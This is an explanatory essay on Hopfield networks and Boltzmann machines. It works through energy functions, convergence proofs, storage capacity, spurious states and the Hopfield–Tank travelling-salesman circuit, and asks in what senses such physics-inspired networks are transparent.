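# Have physics-inspired neural architectures delivered on their promises of transparency?

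## What is an energy function in a neural network?

A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. Training usually sets the weights, and in a large network it is hard to work out what any one weight does. Since 1982 physicists have built a family of networks by starting from an energy function, which assigns a number to every state the network can be in. The network either changes state so that its energy falls, or visits low-energy states more often than high-energy ones. Physicists already had methods for analysing magnets that behave this way, and they hoped to understand these networks with the same methods.

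The standard example is the memory network described in Hopfield (1982), *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. The network starts from a damaged or partial version of a stored pattern and moves by itself to the complete one. Sompolinsky (1988) credits William Little with pointing out the analogy between neural networks and magnets in 1974, but Hopfield's version became popular and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

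### Units, weights and the energy

A Hopfield network has N units. Unit i has a state sᵢ, which is either +1 or −1. (Hopfield's own paper mostly used 1 and 0, for a neuron that fires and one that doesn't.) The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength with which unit j acts on unit i. It is the same in both directions, so wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, and no unit acts on itself. To update unit i, one adds up the states of all the other units, each multiplied by its weight:

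hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ sⱼ  (over all j other than i)

The unit becomes +1 if hᵢ is positive, becomes −1 if hᵢ is negative, and keeps its current value if hᵢ is zero. Only one unit updates at a time.

The weights are calculated with a formula called the Hebbian storage rule. It is an arithmetical version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are repeatedly active together. To store a pattern ξ, a list of N values of +1 or −1, the rule sets wᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ/N, so the weight between two units is positive if they have the same value in the pattern and negative otherwise. To store several patterns, the rule adds up the weights calculated for each.

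The energy of a state is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ  (over all i and j with i ≠ j)

with the ½ there because the sum counts every pair twice. A pair of units lowers E if the two agree and their weight is positive, or if they disagree and it is negative. So E is a measure of how badly the current state fits the weights. The name is borrowed from physics: as Rojas (1996), in *The Hopfield Model*, explains, the formula has the same form as the energy of the Ising model of magnetism, where each unit is an atom pointing up or down and each weight is the magnetic coupling between two atoms.

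### Why the energy never rises

Suppose unit i changes from sᵢ to sᵢ′ while everything else stays put. Only the terms that contain i change. Each of those pairs appears in the sum twice, once with wᵢⱼ and once with wⱼᵢ, and since the two weights are equal the doubling cancels the ½. What remains is

ΔE = −(sᵢ′ − sᵢ) hᵢ

A unit flips only when its state and hᵢ have opposite signs, and its new state has the sign of hᵢ. The bracket is therefore +2 when hᵢ is positive and −2 when it is negative, so ΔE is −2|hᵢ| and every flip lowers the energy. The network can never return to a state it has left, because that would require the energy to rise. Since a network of N units has only 2^N states, the flipping must eventually stop.

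The state where the network stops is an attractor, or stable fixed point. Further updates leave it unchanged, and the network returns to it from nearby states. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. In *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) compare the process to a ball rolling downhill until it rests at the bottom of a valley. The ball's starting point represents the damaged pattern, and the bottom represents the memory.

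*Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025) gives the convergence proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that the proof requires every unit to keep getting its turn to update, a condition that textbooks often omit. If the schedule skips a unit that ought to flip, the energy can stop falling before the network reaches a stable state. When N units take turns in a fixed rotation, the paper proves that N·2^N single-unit updates are always enough to reach one. That is 64 updates for four units and about 10^32 for a hundred, so the bound establishes that the network stops but gives no useful estimate of how soon.

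### An example with four units

To store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) in a network of four units, the Hebbian rule sets the weight to ¼ between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and to −¼ between every other pair.

When the network is in the stored state, all six pairs fit their weights. Each contributes −¼, so the energy is −1.5. Flipping the first unit gives (−1, 1, −1, −1). The three pairs that include unit 1 no longer fit and contribute +¼ each, while the other three still contribute −¼, so the energy rises to 0. An update to unit 1 sums its weighted inputs: ¼ from unit 2, ¼ from unit 3 (a negative weight times a negative state) and ¼ from unit 4. The total is ¾, so the unit becomes +1, which restores the pattern and returns the energy to −1.5. Updating any other unit first would have changed nothing, since each already has the right sign. A schedule that never reached unit 1 would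 leave the network at energy 0 forever, which is the gap that Cipollina and colleagues closed.

The network is small enough to list all sixteen of its states:

| Units that match the stored pattern | Number of states | Energy | Where the network ends up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | stays at the stored pattern |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | the stored pattern |
| 2 | 6 | +0.5 | depends on which unit updates first |
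| 1 | 4 | 0 | the mirror image |
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | stays at the mirror image |

The state in the last row, (−1, −1, 1, 1), is an unwanted mirror image of the stored pattern. It also has energy −1.5 and is just as stable, although nobody stored it, because E depends only on products of two states and flipping every unit leaves those products unchanged. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) makes the same point more generally. It defines the overlap m between the current state and a stored pattern, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for the mirror image. In a Hebbian network, the energy is the sum of −(N/2)m² over the stored patterns (plus a constant if units don't act on themselves). Because m is squared, a pattern and its opposite have the same energy.

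A spurious state is an attractor that matches nothing the network was meant to store. This network has one even with a single stored pattern. Storing more patterns creates more spurious states, and recall breaks down beyond a certain load, called the network's capacity.

In the middle row, where the state matches the stored pattern in two places and differs in two, whichever unit updates first will flip. The network then goes to the stored pattern if that unit differed from it, or to the mirror image if the unit matched. So the basin of a memory depends on the update order as well as the energy function. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) lists the update rule, the temperature and the correlations between patterns among the things that determine a basin's size.

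### What symmetry contributes

The proof relied on wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ. Without this symmetry, a network may never settle, and Rojas gives the smallest example. Unit 1 acts on unit 2 with weight +1, and unit 2 acts on unit 1 with weight −1, so unit 2 copies unit 1, while unit 1 takes the opposite state to unit 2. If the units update in turn, starting with unit 2, the network goes from (1, −1) to (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and back to (1, −1). This cycle repeats forever, and none of the four states is stable.

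One can still write down E for this network, but it is useless because the two weights, +1 and −1, cancel in the formula, giving all four states energy zero. In general, E depends only on the average of the two weights between a pair of units, but an update uses just one of them, so an update may raise E when the weights differ.

The proof requires symmetric weights, but plenty of networks settle without them. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random asymmetric weights. Most often, the network reached a stable state after about four update attempts per unit. In other runs, it fell into a simple cycle or wandered chaotically within a small region. He argued that when weights are asymmetric, the energy change at each flip has two parts, one always negative and the other effectively random, so the network behaves roughly like a symmetric one with some noise added.

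The order of updates also matters, because even a symmetric network can alternate between two states forever if all its units update at the same time. For example, two units joined by a weight of +1 and started at (1, −1) will each copy the other, so they swap states at every update.

### Energies as probabilities

The second use of an energy function deliberately adds noise to the updates. A unit becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2hᵢ/T)), where T is the temperature, instead of always taking the sign of hᵢ. At high T the unit is almost equally likely to take either value, and as T approaches zero the rule becomes Hopfield's. In the four-unit example, the update that repairs unit 1 succeeds with probability 0.82 at T = 1, whereas it was certain to succeed under Hopfield's rule.

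A noisy network never comes to rest, so the useful question is how often it visits each state. For symmetric weights the answer is the Boltzmann distribution:

P(s) = e^(−E(s)/T) / Z

Here Z is the partition function, the sum of e^(−E/T) over all possible states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Cipollina and colleagues also checked by computer that if the network picks units at random, the Boltzmann distribution is the only one it can settle into, whatever state it starts from. Sompolinsky notes that the long-run behaviour of a symmetric network is in this sense equivalent to that of a magnet in equilibrium.

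In the four-unit network at T = 1, Z is about 20.6. The stored pattern and its mirror image each have a probability of 22 per cent. At T = ¼ each has 49 per cent, leaving almost nothing for the other fourteen states. These probabilities don't depend on where the network started, so they can't be used to predict which memory a particular cue will bring back.

Comparing the probabilities of two states takes little computation, because Z cancels from their ratio and only the energy difference remains. Computing the probability of a single state requires Z itself, which has 16 terms for four units and about 10^30 for a hundred, too many to add up directly. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) describes how Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others built the Boltzmann machine on this distribution in 1983–1985, and mentions the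 time-consuming simulations that its learning rule required.

### Four senses of transparency

Someone who calls a network like this transparent could mean any of four things.

*Guaranteed dynamics* means a proof of how the network's state must move. The main example is the convergence theorem, which guarantees that a network will settle if its weights are symmetric and its units update one at a time with none left out, whatever the particular values of the weights. A general recurrent network, one whose connections form loops, has no such guarantee. Krotov and colleagues list cycles and chaos among its possible behaviors.

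*Aggregate laws* are formulas for average behaviour, such as a capacity or an error rate. For a network of 100 units storing 10 random patterns, Hopfield treated the interference between patterns as random noise and calculated a 0.91 per cent chance of error in any given bit. This implies that about 40 per cent of the patterns should remain error-free. In his simulation 60 per cent did, which is decent agreement for such a rough calculation. But the formula describes only the average pattern, so one has to run the network to find out which of the ten will fail.

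*Readable parameters* are individual weights or units with a meaning that someone can check. A Hopfield network with one stored pattern has readable weights. A positive weight between units 1 and 2, for example, means that they agree in the pattern. When the four-unit network also stores a second pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), units 1 and 2 agree in one pattern and disagree in the other, so the two contributions cancel and the weight between them is zero. Only two weights are nonzero, −½ between units 1 and 4 and −½ between units 2 and 3. Each weight now sums contributions from all the patterns, and a zero could equally mean that nothing was ever stored. Dehghani writes that "No single coupling contains a readable copy" of a memory. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks physics roots* contrasts this with ordinary computer memory, which keeps each item in a specific place.

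*Explained outputs* are accounts of why the network gave a particular answer to a particular input. The output for the damaged pattern above can be explained completely. Unit 1 became +1 because each of the other three units pushed it that way by ¼, and the weights behind those pushes come from the one stored pattern. Outputs of larger networks are harder to explain. When Hopfield started 30-unit networks with five stored patterns from random states, about 10 per cent of the runs ended in "stable states of no obvious meaning". The theorem explains why those runs stopped, but not why they stopped in those particular states.

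A network can be transparent in one of these senses and opaque in another. If symmetric weights are chosen at random, the convergence proof still holds, but the network stores nothing and its weights have no meaning. The two-unit network that cycles forever has no useful energy function, but one of its weights means "copy" and the other "reverse", so anyone can explain each step it takes.

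## What did the physicists of the 1980s promise?

Physicists in the 1980s promised networks with guaranteed dynamics and laws describing their aggregate behavior. They said little about whether people could read the networks' parameters, and some of their arguments implied that individual weights wouldn't matter much. The word "transparent" came later, most prominently around the 2024 Nobel Prize.

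### Hopfield's claims

Since the 1950s, researchers had studied perceptrons, networks in which signals mostly travel forward from input to output. Hopfield wrote in 1982 that the analysis of networks with strong backward connections had "proved intractable". All his interesting results came from such connections, so he was claiming, in part, that he could analyse a kind of network that others could not.

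Hopfield's approach came from the physics of matter. Sound waves need colliding molecules, but almost any reasonable force between the molecules will produce the waves. He hoped that memory was similar, and looked for "collective properties that are robust against change in the model details". This was also practical, because nobody knew the details of real neurons well enough to build a model that relied on them.

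He tested the idea by degrading his network. In one simulation he replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1, which discards the strength of each connection. With 100 units, nine stored patterns then produced about as many errors as twelve had with the full weights. In another he kept only one of the two connections between each pair of units. Errors became more common, but the network still found stable states. He suggested that chips built this way would tolerate broken parts much better than normal circuits.

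This promise is about aggregate behaviour, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that individual parameters are readable. If discarding the size of every weight loses only about a quarter of the patterns, the exact size of any one weight can't explain much.

Neurobiologists and circuit engineers doubted that real neurons or circuits would behave like the model, whose units jump between two values at random moments. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, answered them with a smoother version. Each unit has an input uᵢ and an output Vᵢ = g(uᵢ), where g is an S-shaped curve. Leaving out external inputs and giving every unit the same electrical properties, the input changes as

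C duᵢ/dt = Σ wᵢⱼVⱼ − uᵢ/R

where C is a capacitance and R a resistance. The new energy is the old formula with V in place of s, plus a term (1/R)∫g⁻¹(V)dV for each unit, integrated from 0 to Vᵢ. If the weights are symmetric,

dE/dt = −C Σ (g⁻¹)′(Vᵢ) (dVᵢ/dt)²

The square can't be negative, and g⁻¹ increases because g does, so the energy falls until every output stops changing. When g is very steep, the stable states correspond one to one with those of the two-state network. As g flattens, they disappear one at a time until only the state with all outputs at zero is left.

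Hopfield concluded that a real circuit with symmetric weights and fast enough amplifiers "cannot oscillate or display chaotic behavior", which is a guarantee about its dynamics. He took the "pragmatic view" that approximate symmetry would be enough.

### A more general theorem, and a warning

Cohen and Grossberg (1983), of Boston University's mathematics department, had by then published a stability theorem for a much wider class of systems:

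dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ(xᵢ) [bᵢ(xᵢ) − Σ cᵢₖ dₖ(xₖ)]

Here xᵢ is the activity of unit i, and bᵢ describes how that activity would grow or decay by itself. dₖ is the signal that unit k sends, cᵢₖ is how strongly that signal inhibits unit i, and aᵢ scales how fast unit i's activity changes. Cohen and Grossberg found a function that never rises as the system changes, provided that cᵢₖ = cₖᵢ, every aᵢ is positive and no signal weakens as activity grows. Mathematicians call this a Liapunov function, and an energy function that only falls is one example. The equation covers models of competing animal species as well as neural networks.

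They wanted a theorem that held for every choice of parameters because a learning network keeps changing its own parameters in ways its designer can't predict. With such a theorem, the designer knows that learning won't make the network start oscillating, as long as the symmetry survives. They called fast symmetric feedback a "robust design constraint". They also made clear that each new set of parameters may turn the same input into a different pattern of activity, and that the theorem guarantees only that the network will be able to store whatever pattern results.

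Their paper also contains a warning about approximate symmetry. Take three competing units, with

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁ − αx₂ − βx₃)

and the same equation for the other two with the labels rotated. Grossberg and others had proved that if β > 1 > α and α + β > 2, the activities oscillate forever unless all three start out equal. The values α = 0.99 and β = 1.02 meet these conditions, although the two weights between each pair of units then differ by only 0.03.

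So Hopfield's "approximate symmetry" was a reasonable bet about typical networks, based on simulations, not a theorem. Sompolinsky reported in 1988 that large two-state networks with random asymmetry never settle, even without noise. But if the asymmetry is weak enough, the chaotic motion stays within a small region around each memory, and averaging over time still recovers some of the memory.

### Who came first

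Hopfield credited his storage rule to earlier work by the physicist Leon Cooper and others, and cited William Little and Shun-ichi Amari among those who had worked on the same question. Little's networks updated every unit at once and depended on the relative timing of signals. Other researchers had built linear memories, whose output is proportional to their input. Given a cue that is 60 per cent one pattern and 40 per cent another, a linear memory returns a useless mixture in the same proportions. Hopfield's threshold units would very probably settle on the output associated with the stronger pattern.

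Stephen Grossberg had been analysing networks as systems of nonlinear differential equations since at least the early 1970s, when he wrote *Pattern Learning by Functional-Differential Neural Networks with Arbitrary Path Weights*, but Hopfield did not cite him in 1982. Grossberg derived his equations from psychological postulates rather than from the physics of magnets.

The publication dates partly support each side. Hopfield's energy argument for two-state units appeared in April 1982, and Cohen and Grossberg submitted their theorem that August. But their theorem was in print before Hopfield's continuous model, whose equations have the same form. Cohen and Grossberg assumed that units inhibit one another, while Hopfield allowed weights of either sign, but the step showing that the energy never rises works for both. In 1984 Hopfield cited a 1973 paper by Grossberg among "many general theorems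 about stability" but did not cite Cohen and Grossberg's 1983 paper. He argued that his system was important for its correspondence with a two-state network, and so with elementary computing devices, as well as for its stability.

In *Moving boundaries*, the biophysicist William Bialek (2024) thinks several such origin stories can be true at once, though he notes that people often treat them as rivals because credit for a whole discipline seems to be at stake. He writes that earlier theorists had considered weights of any kind, and that Hopfield made progress by "taking a step backward" to symmetric ones.

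### Why spin-glass physicists moved in

A spin glass is a magnet in which some pairs of atoms tend to point the same way and others tend to point in opposite ways, more or less at random. No arrangement fits the tendencies of every pair, so the material has many low-energy states. Giorgio Parisi had solved the standard model of such materials shortly before Hopfield's paper appeared. A Hopfield network storing random patterns is mathematically a special kind of spin glass, so physicists could apply their new methods to it.

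It was also an attractive problem. The spin-glass theorist Marc Mézard (2024), in *Nobel Prize 2024*, points out that an ordinary magnet stores one bit robustly, since its atoms collectively point up or down and losing a few makes no difference. A spin glass has far more states, but storing anything in them requires a way to choose what they are, which Hopfield's weights provided. Sompolinsky told Physics Today that physicists usually start from the interactions and look for the low-energy states, whereas Hopfield started from the states he wanted and looked for interactions that would produce them. Eytan Domany, another physicist who joined the field, explained the attraction more simply, saying that physicists are curious and "arrogant—in a positive way", and that everyone is excited about understanding the brain.

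In 1985 Bell Labs held a day of lectures in Hopfield's honour, according to a writer for Fair Observer (2024) who attended. Physicists' main preprint server, arXiv, still has a single category for "disordered systems and neural networks".

Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky in Jerusalem produced the most thorough analysis. In *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985), they studied a network that grows without limit while the number of stored patterns stays fixed. They showed that, below a certain temperature, Little's model and Hopfield's behave identically in the long run, although Little's updates all its units together and Hopfield's updates them one at a time. Hopfield had hoped for this insensitivity to detail. In *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks* (1985), they let the number of patterns grow with the network and calculated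 its capacity. Sompolinsky later described their work in *Deciphering the mysteries of the neural code* as "one of the first rigorous, quantitative theories of collective computation" in large networks.

These physicists' methods show what they valued in a model. In *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics*, Coolen (2000) writes that the strategy of statistical mechanics is to "abandon any ambition" to solve a system element by element and to calculate a few large-scale quantities instead. In a Hopfield network, the main one is the overlap between the network's state and a stored pattern. The Jerusalem calculation averages over the random patterns, according to an article in Europhysics News (1990). Because the patterns determine the weights, it also averages over the weights and so discards the information needed to explain a particular network's answer.

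### How other fields responded

*Modeling Brain Function* (Amit, 1989) gave a cheerful account of the reception, though even there nobody outside physics had adopted much. Biologists had begun to ask whether they could observe the predicted properties in real brains. Computer scientists "would not rule out" the ideas as a route to parallel processing, psychologists hoped for new metaphors, and technologists had added the networks to their list of "future industries for sale".

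Sompolinsky was blunter in 1988, writing that the effect on neuroscience had been "marginal so far" and calling the models "gross oversimplifications of biology". Hopfield's model uses symmetric connections, which are rare between real neurons. Its random patterns require about half the units to be active, while activity in the cortex is usually far lower. A cortical neuron generally either excites its neighbours or inhibits them, but a Hopfield unit does both. Physicists were working on variants that removed some of these problems, and Sompolinsky hoped theorists would soon make concrete, testable predictions.

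Sompolinsky was no more certain about the networks' value for computing. Hopfield and David Tank had proposed circuits for optimization problems such as the travelling salesman's, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. They made the circuit's energy represent the length of the route, so that a stable state represents a solution. Of everything the physicists offered, this came closest to readable parameters, because the designer derives the weights from the problem and knows what they are for. The circuits found good though usually not optimal routes in small cases. Sompolinsky questioned whether they would help with large ones, and wrote that nobody had yet shown that such networks could compute anything better than a conventional computer.

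### The retelling after the Nobel Prize

Marco Baiesi and Samir Suweis, physicists at the University of Padua, write in *The enduring relevance of simple machine learning models* (Europhysics News, 2025) that Hopfield's and Hinton's work exemplifies "interpretability and elegance". They praise the models' transparency and contrast them with "black-box" systems that have billions of parameters. They argue that Boltzmann machines have a "transparent way of processing data features" because an explicit probability for each configuration lets people understand why the model favours some patterns over others.

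The words "transparent" and "interpretable" do not appear in Hopfield's papers of 1982 and 1984 or in Sompolinsky's survey. Sompolinsky called the models "accessible to systematic investigations", which means that a theorist can solve them. Amit comes closest to the later language in the preface to his book, where he lists "clarity" among the field's attractions. But he attributes that clarity to "the quantitative analysis of the properties of such networks", so he too is praising laws of aggregate behavior.

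Bialek writes that Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski emphasised in 1985 that their network, the Boltzmann machine, spreads its representation of the data across all its hidden units (those not directly connected to the data) and doesn't necessarily assign one feature to each. This should have discouraged anyone hoping to understand such a network by examining it unit by unit.

Baiesi and Suweis have evidence from a simplified design, the restricted Boltzmann machine, but they say its connections are easiest to interpret when there are few hidden units. Their example has ten hidden units and was trained on 6,000 images of the handwritten digits 3, 8 and 9. Their argument from explicit probabilities is weaker, because a probability measures how strongly a model favours a pattern, and finding out why means tracing the pattern's energy back to a large number of weights. Simona Cocco and Rémi Monasson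 (2025) write in *Learning with artificial and natural neural networks*, in the same issue of the magazine, that the way strong and varied interactions shape a Boltzmann machine's favoured states is "notoriously difficult to understand", and that Hinton and his collaborators recognised this from the start.

Other retellings stay closer to the original claims. Mézard credits Hopfield with predicting that collective memory would survive the addition of more biological detail, and thinks four decades of computational neuroscience have proved him right. Bialek suspects that emergence may even make a network's parameters harder to interpret. It is nearly impossible to say what a single node of a modern network does, and he suggests that this may be inevitable when a network's abilities arise collectively.

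Hopfield set a demanding standard for understanding in physics when he wrote, in a 2014 essay that Bialek quotes, that "you should be able to take anything apart", work out how the parts relate and predict the behaviour of the whole. He doesn't think anyone can do this for current AI. In October 2024, the month of the prize, he said that modern systems left him "very unnerved" because he did not understand their limits. When Physics Today asked why more people weren't working on the biggest questions about how such networks function, he answered that "nobody knows where to start".

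## What did the mathematics of Hopfield networks establish?

The physicists' firmest result is that a large Hopfield network with Hebbian weights can recall up to about 0.138N random patterns, where N is the number of units, and that recall collapses beyond that point. A few lines of algebra show why stored patterns interfere with one another, but calculating where recall collapses required the much more difficult methods of spin-glass physics.

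### How stored patterns interfere

Suppose the network stores P patterns whose bits are all independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Write ξᵢ^μ for the value of unit i in pattern μ. If the network is exactly in pattern 1, the input to unit i is

hᵢ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ ξⱼ^1  (over all patterns μ and all units j other than i)

The terms for pattern 1 itself add up to ξᵢ^1 times (N − 1)/N, so they push the unit towards its correct value with a strength of almost exactly 1. This is the signal. The other patterns contribute (P − 1)(N − 1) terms, each equally likely to be +1/N or −1/N. Their sum is the noise. It has an average of zero and a variance of about P/N, and in a large network it follows the normal curve. The unit flips to the wrong value only if the noise opposes the signal and exceeds it, which happens with probability

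Q(√(N/P))

where Q(x) is the fraction of the normal curve more than x standard deviations above the average. Krotov and colleagues get the same ratio of signal to noise as a special case of a formula for a wider family of networks.

At P/N = 0.1, the probability that a bit is wrong is Q(3.16), or about 0.0008, so a network of 1,000 units storing 100 patterns would average less than one wrong bit per pattern. At P/N = 0.138, the probability is Q(2.69), or about 0.0036, which is three or four bits in 1,000. Hopfield's estimate for ten patterns in 100 units was 0.0091, more than ten times the 0.0008 calculated here for the same load, because his units took the values 1 and 0. About half the units are at 0 and add nothing to the sum, which halves the signal but divides the typical size of the noise only by √2.

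This estimate covers only the first update, so it leaves out what happens once a few units have flipped and send wrong values to all the others. It also does not predict a collapse. At P/N = 0.2, well past the point where real networks fail, it predicts that only 1.3 per cent of bits will be wrong.

### What the replica calculation added

Amit and colleagues calculated where the errors end up. They started from the partition function Z, whose logarithm gives the large-scale properties of a network's states. To get results for typical patterns, they had to average that logarithm over every possible set of random patterns, which is hard to do. Spin-glass physicists handled this difficulty with the replica method, which uses the fact that ln Z is the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n shrinks to zero. For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies of the network with the same weights,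 and its average is manageable. Physicists work out the answer for whole numbers and then extrapolate to n = 0.

With no noise in the updates (T = 0), the answer comes down to three equations. Let α be the load P/N and m the overlap between the network's final state and the pattern it is recalling:

m = erf(m/√(2rα))

r = 1/(1 − C)²

C = √(2/(πrα)) · e^(−m²/(2rα))

Here erf is the error function, which expresses areas under the normal curve. The new quantity, r, measures how much the interference has grown by the time the network settles. The variance of the noise is now rα, instead of α as in the simple estimate. Wrong bits bring the state slightly closer to the other patterns, which increases the interference and produces more wrong bits.

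At α = 0.1, this feedback hardly matters: the equations give r ≈ 1.04 and an error rate of 0.10 per cent, against 0.08 per cent at the first update. At α = 0.138, r is about 1.5, the overlap m is 0.967 and roughly 1.5 per cent of bits are wrong, four times as many as at the first update. For any larger α, the only solution is m = 0. The theory therefore predicts that the overlap will drop straight from 0.967 to zero, with no range of loads where recall is mediocre.

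The same three physicists reported in *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987) that simulated networks loaded above the threshold still retain some overlap with the stored patterns, but make too many errors for the recall to be useful.

The calculation also reconciled earlier results that seemed to conflict. Hopfield had estimated from simulations that a network of N units could store between 0.1N and 0.2N patterns. Gérard Weisbuch and Edward Posner had separately proved that the patterns are exactly stable only up to N/(2 ln N), a fraction of N that shrinks as N grows. Both were right, because Hopfield's estimate allowed a few wrong bits in recall and the proofs allowed none. Tolerating those errors makes the capacity proportional to the size of the network. A network of 1,000 units can recall about 72 patterns perfectly and 138 nearly perfectly. For a million units,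 the figures are about 36,000 and 138,000.

Physicists call a map of which kinds of state exist under which conditions a phase diagram. Along its T = 0 edge, Amit and colleagues found these regions:

| Patterns per unit | Stable states | Lowest energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above 0.138 | spin-glass states only | spin-glass states |
| 0.051 to 0.138 | memories and spin-glass states | spin-glass states |
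| 0.03 to 0.051 | memories and spin-glass states | memories |
| below 0.03 | memories, spin-glass states and mixtures of patterns | memories |

Spin-glass states are attractors that have no substantial overlap with any stored pattern. The second row is surprising because it covers most of the range in which the memory works. At α = 0.138, a spin-glass state has an energy of −0.61 per unit, compared with −0.50 for a memory. A network that found its lowest-energy state would therefore fail to recall any stored pattern. Recall succeeds because the network starts near a stored pattern and energy barriers that grow in proportion to N keep it there.

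### A catalogue of wrong answers

The theory also describes the spurious states in some detail. The simplest after the mirror images are mixtures of three patterns, in which each unit takes the value that at least two of the three share. A unit disagrees with the first pattern only if the second and third patterns both do, which happens a quarter of the time. The other three-quarters of the units match, so the overlap with the first pattern is ¾ − ¼ = ½, as it is with the other two.

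A mixture is stable for much the same reason as a memory, but by a smaller margin. In a mixture state, the three patterns push each unit with a strength of (1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 1.5 if they agree about it, and (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5 if one differs. Three-quarters of the units are in the second case, and receive half the signal that they would in a memory. This is why interference destroys the mixtures at a load of about 0.03, long before it destroys the memories. Random noise in the updates has a similar effect. When a network stores only a few patterns, the mixtures disappear above a temperature of 0.46, while the memories last until the temperature reaches 1. Moderate noise can therefore make recall more reliable.

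Mixtures are also very numerous, since any three patterns can form one and any of the three can be replaced by its mirror image. With 20 patterns there are 9,120 combinations, compared with 40 memories and mirror images. Whether most runs end in a mixture, however, depends on the sizes of the basins of attraction, which the replica calculation doesn't describe.

The catalogue does help to explain individual outputs. If a run ends in an unfamiliar state, one can compute its overlap with every stored pattern, and three values near one half identify it as a mixture. Spin-glass states remain unexplained, because by definition they resemble nothing in particular. (Researchers have since looked for spurious states in diffusion models, which generate images.)

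### What the result assumes

In applying the replica method, Amit and colleagues assumed that all the copies of the network were interchangeable. They knew that this assumption fails at zero temperature because it produces a negative entropy, which is impossible when entropy is the logarithm of a number of states. The entropy is only −0.0014 per unit for the memories, but the error is fifty times larger for the spin-glass states. They expected a full treatment to raise the threshold slightly above 0.138 and otherwise change little for the memories, and their later simulations supported this. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* (Rooke, Krotov and colleagues, 2026) still gives the capacity as about 0.138N.

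The theory also assumes the limit of infinitely many units, weights set by the Hebbian rule, and random patterns. These assumptions matter more to anyone who wants to use such a network.

Hebbian weights turn out to be far from the best available. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how many random patterns a network could hold if one were free to choose any weights at all. Pattern μ is stable if every unit's input has the right sign, that is, if

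ξᵢ^μ Σ wᵢⱼ ξⱼ^μ > 0

for every unit i. Each pattern adds one such condition on the weights leading into a unit, and so rules out some of their possible values. In a large network there are no values left once the number of patterns passes 2N. The Hebbian rule reaches about 7 per cent of this limit.

Gardner's limit of 2N counts stable patterns, but a memory must also recover a pattern from a damaged copy. At the limit, the stability conditions are only barely satisfied, so a little damage is enough to lose a pattern. Each condition also involves only the weights coming into one unit, so wᵢⱼ need not equal wⱼᵢ, and the convergence proof applies only if the designer imposes symmetry as an extra requirement. Still, there is plenty of room between the Hebbian rule's 0.138N and 2N. *High Capacity Recurrent Associative Memories*, by Davey, Hunt and Adams, reviews training methods that reach much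 higher capacities than the Hebbian rule. The trained weights are somewhat harder to interpret, since a weight is no longer a tally of how often two units agree. Later designs with different energy functions store far more.

The assumption of random patterns is the hardest to defend, because hardly anyone wants to store random patterns. If each bit is instead +1 with probability 75 per cent, any two patterns have an average overlap of ¼, and the interference no longer averages out to zero. It pushes every unit towards +1, with an average strength of (P − 1)/8. The signal holding a unit at −1 has a strength of only 1, so with more than nine patterns the interference is on average stronger than the signal, however many units the network has. A network of a million units should hold 138,000 random patterns, but it would start to lose these biased ones at about ten.

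The states the network finds in their place can be useful. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) studies networks that store many noisy examples of the same thing. The network may lose the examples, but it can form a new attractor, the prototype, that was never stored and represents what they have in common. The paper's condition for the prototype's stability depends partly on the number of examples and how noisy they are. In the biased case above, the prototype would be the state with every unit at +1. Whether this state counts as spurious depends on whether the user wanted the examples or their average.

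Related patterns can also make storage easier, given suitable weights. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* describes trained networks whose capacity grows exponentially with their size. This is consistent with Gardner's limit, which applies to unrelated patterns. So 0.138N and 2N are poor guides to how many patterns from a particular dataset a network can store until somebody has measured how those patterns are correlated.

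### An energy function for the travelling salesman

The most ambitious test of the energy function was a circuit for the travelling-salesman problem. In *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems*, Hopfield and Tank (1985) arranged the continuous units of Hopfield's 1984 model, with outputs between 0 and 1, in a square. Each row stands for one of the n cities and each column for a position in the closed tour. If the unit in row A and column 6 is on, city A comes sixth. A valid tour has exactly one unit on in every row and every column.

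Write V_Xi for the output of the unit for city X in position i, and d_XY for the distance between two cities. The energy has four parts:

(A/2) Σ V_Xi V_Xj  (one city, two different positions)

(B/2) Σ V_Xi V_Yi  (one position, two different cities)

(C/2) (Σ V_Xi − n)²  (the wrong number of units on)

(D/2) Σ d_XY V_Xi (V_Y,i+1 + V_Y,i−1)  (the length of the tour)

The first three are penalty terms, meant to raise the energy of invalid states. The last measures the length of the tour, which the user wants to minimize. Multiplying everything out gives weights that are unusually easy to interpret for a neural network: −A between units in the same row, −B between units in the same column, −C between all pairs, and −D times the distance between two cities if their units are in neighbouring columns.

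Hopfield and Tank simulated the ten-city traveling salesman problem with 100 units. They chose the constants A = B = D = 500 and C = 200 through what they called an "anecdotal exploration". Of 20 runs from slightly different random starts, 16 ended in valid tours, and about half of all 20 found one of the two shortest of the 181,440 possible tours.

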